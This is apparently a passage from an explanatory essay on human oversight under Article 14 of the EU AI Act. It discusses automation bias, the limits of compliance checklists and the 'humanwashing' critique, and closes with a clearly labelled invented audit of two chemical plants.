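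The documentation is the weak point, because a company could have every kind of document AESIA lists and still not know how many planted errors its staff missed. The list has 32 kinds that may help to show compliance, including manuals, requirements and governance procedures. For the forced-error mode, it contains only manuals describing the function, although elsewhere in the guideline AESIA tells deployers to analyse people's responses.

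### Checklists and experiments

Checklists in general have the same problem. Langer and colleagues point out that a checklist for Article 14 could grow indefinitely, since someone could always add an item on the overseer's skills or the length of a shift.

Punzi and colleagues worked with an Italian bank to turn Articles 9 to 15 and an annex on documentation into a toolkit of 94 checklist items and 488 questions for providers of recruitment software. One question on Article 14 asks which tools help overseers to interpret the system's output. The suggested evidence is the output of those tools, which would show that an explanation exists but not that a recruiter understands it. The toolkit is meant to help developers collect evidence and think about their design. It may do this well, but Punzi and colleagues leave an empirical evaluation for later.

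An experiment can show whether people catch errors, but Langer and colleagues acknowledge that its results may not carry over to another workplace. A crew that does well with one reactor may do badly with another that has twice as many alarms. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for instance by running an experiment when the checklist gives no clear answer.

For a plant, that trigger is too narrow, because a checklist can give a clear but wrong answer. If a supervisor has signed the training form and the stop button works, every box gets ticked and nobody sees a reason to run the experiment. It makes more sense to choose the method according to what is being checked. An auditor can check by inspection whether the button works, whether operators have written authority to shut down and whether the gas detector feeds the model. Tests and interviews are needed to find out whether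 operators notice wrong advice, understand the figures and dare to use their authority.

Langer and colleagues also warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and that a company can always justify its arrangement afterwards as the best possible one. A plant can make such a justification harder by writing down the pass mark before the test. If it has already required a crew to miss fewer than one planted error in ten, it cannot easily decide after the test that missing three in ten is good enough.

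### Awareness of automation bias

A provider can comply with the letter of Article 14(4)(b) without reducing mistakes. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) points out that the provider has to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, which is different from reducing it. The students in Skitka's flying task knew their monitor could be wrong but still followed most of its wrong instructions.

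Laux and Ruschemeier also find that the Act's duty on automation bias doesn't match the causes of that bias. The Act mentions automation bias only in the article addressed to providers, who control the screen and the instructions. But the bias appears among the deployer's staff, and the deployer controls their workload, their working environment and much of their training.

| Cause of over-reliance | Who can change it | Relevant duty |
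|---|---|---|
| The top action flashes and the alternatives are hidden | Provider | Article 14 |
| The instructions do not mention the gas detector | Provider | Article 14 |
| The operator has five alarms a minute | Deployer | Article 26(2), if "support" includes time |
| Managers criticise needless shutdowns | Deployer | Article 26(2), if "authority" means authority in practice |

Laux and Ruschemeier close the gap by reading the two articles together. One requires deployers to give overseers the necessary competence, training and support, and the other treats automation bias as a danger to oversight. They infer that a deployer should have to act on the causes of automation bias that it controls. They call this reading plausible rather than certain. No court can have ruled on it yet, because the duties do not yet apply.

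They also reject the view that a provider need only put a warning in the manual. Article 14 requires effective oversight, so a warning that changes nothing should not count. A provider could reply that "enable" means giving people the means of oversight, and that it cannot control how a plant's staff use them. This reply is somewhat persuasive when the problem is staffing, but much less so when the provider's own screen hides the evidence.

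Stronger duties could lead a provider afraid of a fine to attach a warning to every recommendation, and operators might then start to reject good advice. In the invented upset, an operator who always shut down would lose 80,000 euros each time, compared with an average of 52,000 for one who always followed the list. Laux and Ruschemeier note that the Act does not address the opposite bias, in which people distrust an algorithm even when it is more accurate.

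Proving a breach would be difficult too. Accepting one wrong recommendation doesn't establish automation bias, because the operator may have weighed the evidence and still been wrong. Psychologists normally need many decisions to detect the bias, and repeating them for a court would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on experts who examine the working conditions and the time stamps. In some fields, it isn't clear what the unbiased decision would have been. Their example is hiring software that invites three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's invitation rate is 75% of the men's, below the 80% threshold its provider uses, but people can still disagree about whether the selection was unfair.

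Oversight is easier to test in a plant because engineers can decide before a simulator run whether the line is leaking and what the operator should do. The company can repeat the run with 20 people, so scientific difficulty is no excuse for not testing.

Laux and Ruschemeier argued that harmonised standards should refer to the state of research on how people work with AI, so that the requirement develops with the evidence. They doubted that standards bodies would want to prescribe an experiment for every high-risk system. The heading on testing in prEN 18229-3 suggests the drafters have at least taken up the idea.

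### Whether oversight makes unsafe software acceptable

Some critics think oversight duties can be worse than having none. Ben Green argued in a 2022 paper on government algorithms that oversight policies assume people can supervise algorithms effectively, and that the evidence does not support this. An agency can then adopt a flawed system, assign an employee to oversee it and avoid blame for the results. Green wrote that such policies "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government".

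In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) extend the charge to the way companies and writers talk about AI. They compare the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing because the phrase reassures people without telling them what the human does. EU data protection law can encourage this. As they describe it, the law's right to an explanation covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so companies have a reason to put a person somewhere in the process. They recommend asking what effect the person has and whether any work has shown it, and would call the claim humanwashing if there is no evident effect.

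One reply is that a control room differs from the systems Wilson and colleagues have in mind. They accept that a real loop exists where sensors send readings to a controller and commands go back to the equipment, as in Sheridan's early work on remote control. They object to using the word for decisions about loans or benefits, where nothing returns in this way. An operator who changes a flow and sees the pressure respond is in a real loop, but may still accept bad advice. The reply therefore addresses the complaint about language better than the complaint about safety.

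Another reply relies on the text of Article 14, which requires effective oversight in addition to the Act's other requirements. A provider therefore may not use an operator to make up for careless design. This prohibits the practice Green describes, but whether it prevents it depends on what authorities accept as proof of effective oversight. If they accept a name on a rota and a signed form, Green's criticism will apply to plants as much as to government offices.

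The objection that human oversight excuses faulty software is hardest to answer when the oversight is good. If a crew catches nine in ten wrong recommendations, the remaining risk may look tolerable, and the company may keep software that is wrong far too often. The provider should therefore have to report how often the software is wrong before anybody corrects it, and improve it where practical.

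### The audit

In this exercise, the invented plant's software counts as high-risk and the duties already apply. The provider has adopted the better screen, but the model still does not use the gas detector. The company has named the night-shift supervisor as the designated person, with the authority and support described earlier. The company decided in advance that crews would pass if they missed fewer than one in ten planted errors. All results below are invented.

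| Requirement | What is in place | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective oversight of risks to people, 14(1) and (2) | The better screen and a trained crew | The crew caught all 29 wrong recommendations to switch valves while the detector sounded, and rejected 2 of 40 right ones | Met for this kind of error |
| Proportionate measures, 14(3) | A risk file that allows four minutes for a feed upset, and a forecast before any valve moves | The slowest operator ordered a shutdown 70 seconds after the ranking appeared | Met |
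| Understanding limits, 14(4)(a) | Instructions that list the causes and readings the model uses | Nine of ten overseers knew it ignores the detector, but only three knew it cannot recognise a blockage | Partly met |
| Awareness of automation bias, 14(4)(b) | Training with examples of wrong advice | All ten could explain the bias, but crews followed 6 of 12 wrong diagnoses | Met in wording, not in effect |
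| Interpreting the output, 14(4)(c) | Expected losses, and the reading that would put shutdown first | All ten could say what the figures mean and when to shut down | Met |
| Disregarding, overriding or reversing, 14(4)(d) | One-click rejection, and shutdown without permission | Operators did both in the simulator, and no one faced criticism for a live rejection | Met |
| Stopping in a safe state, 14(4)(e) | A switch that clears the ranking and leaves the trends and alarms | Crews completed three simulated upsets by hand after using it | Met |
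| Competent and supported overseers, 26(2) | A named supervisor and deputy, with no outside duties during an upset | The rota, the test results and interviews about past shutdowns | Met |

The plant does not pass yet. Good results in six rows do not make up for crews accepting half of the wrong diagnoses, because an operator who believes the wrong cause may choose a dangerous action without any obvious warning. The 29 successes do not make up for it either, because people who learn to catch one kind of error may still miss another. The provider should add the blockage to the model or state prominently that the model does not include it. The company should train crews on wrong diagnoses and test them again with new examples.

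The same company has a second plant with identical software. An auditor there finds that every shift has a named supervisor and that the log contains every field in the record described earlier.

| Requirement | What is in place | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named overseer | A supervisor on the rota for every hour | In 14 of the last 20 upsets, the supervisor was at the loading bay | Fails: the overseer lacks the time |
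| Automatic logs | A complete and accurate log | All 60 recommendations have full entries | Met |
| Ability to reject the advice | A reject button, but a shutdown needs the site manager's approval | Reaching the manager took five minutes on average, and a leak can cause harm within four | Fails |
| Awareness of automation bias | A signed form from every operator | Crews caught 4 of 20 planted errors at the plant's normal alarm rate | Fails |
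| Proportionate measures | A risk file stating that a human is in the loop | It gives no reaction time and no measure for an alarm flood | Fails |
| A stop function | A switch that clears the ranking | It works | Met |

An auditor who looked only for a name, a log, a reject button, signed forms and a stop switch would have passed this plant, but the log is the best evidence against it. Operators accepted all 60 recommendations, usually within three seconds. Checking the gas detector takes 20 seconds, so even if every recommendation was right, operators who accepted that quickly could not have known it.

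The company is responsible for most of these failures under Article 26(2), because the first plant had a far better arrangement with the same software. The company can remove the approval rule in a day. Reducing the alarms and finding someone else for the loading bay will take longer, and until then it should hide the ranking at the second plant, provided the crew has practised working without it. The provider may share the blame. If its instructions never mentioned that overseers need enough time to check the detector and the power to shut down alone, it failed to identify the measures that Article 14(3) requires, which the first plant adopted without its help.
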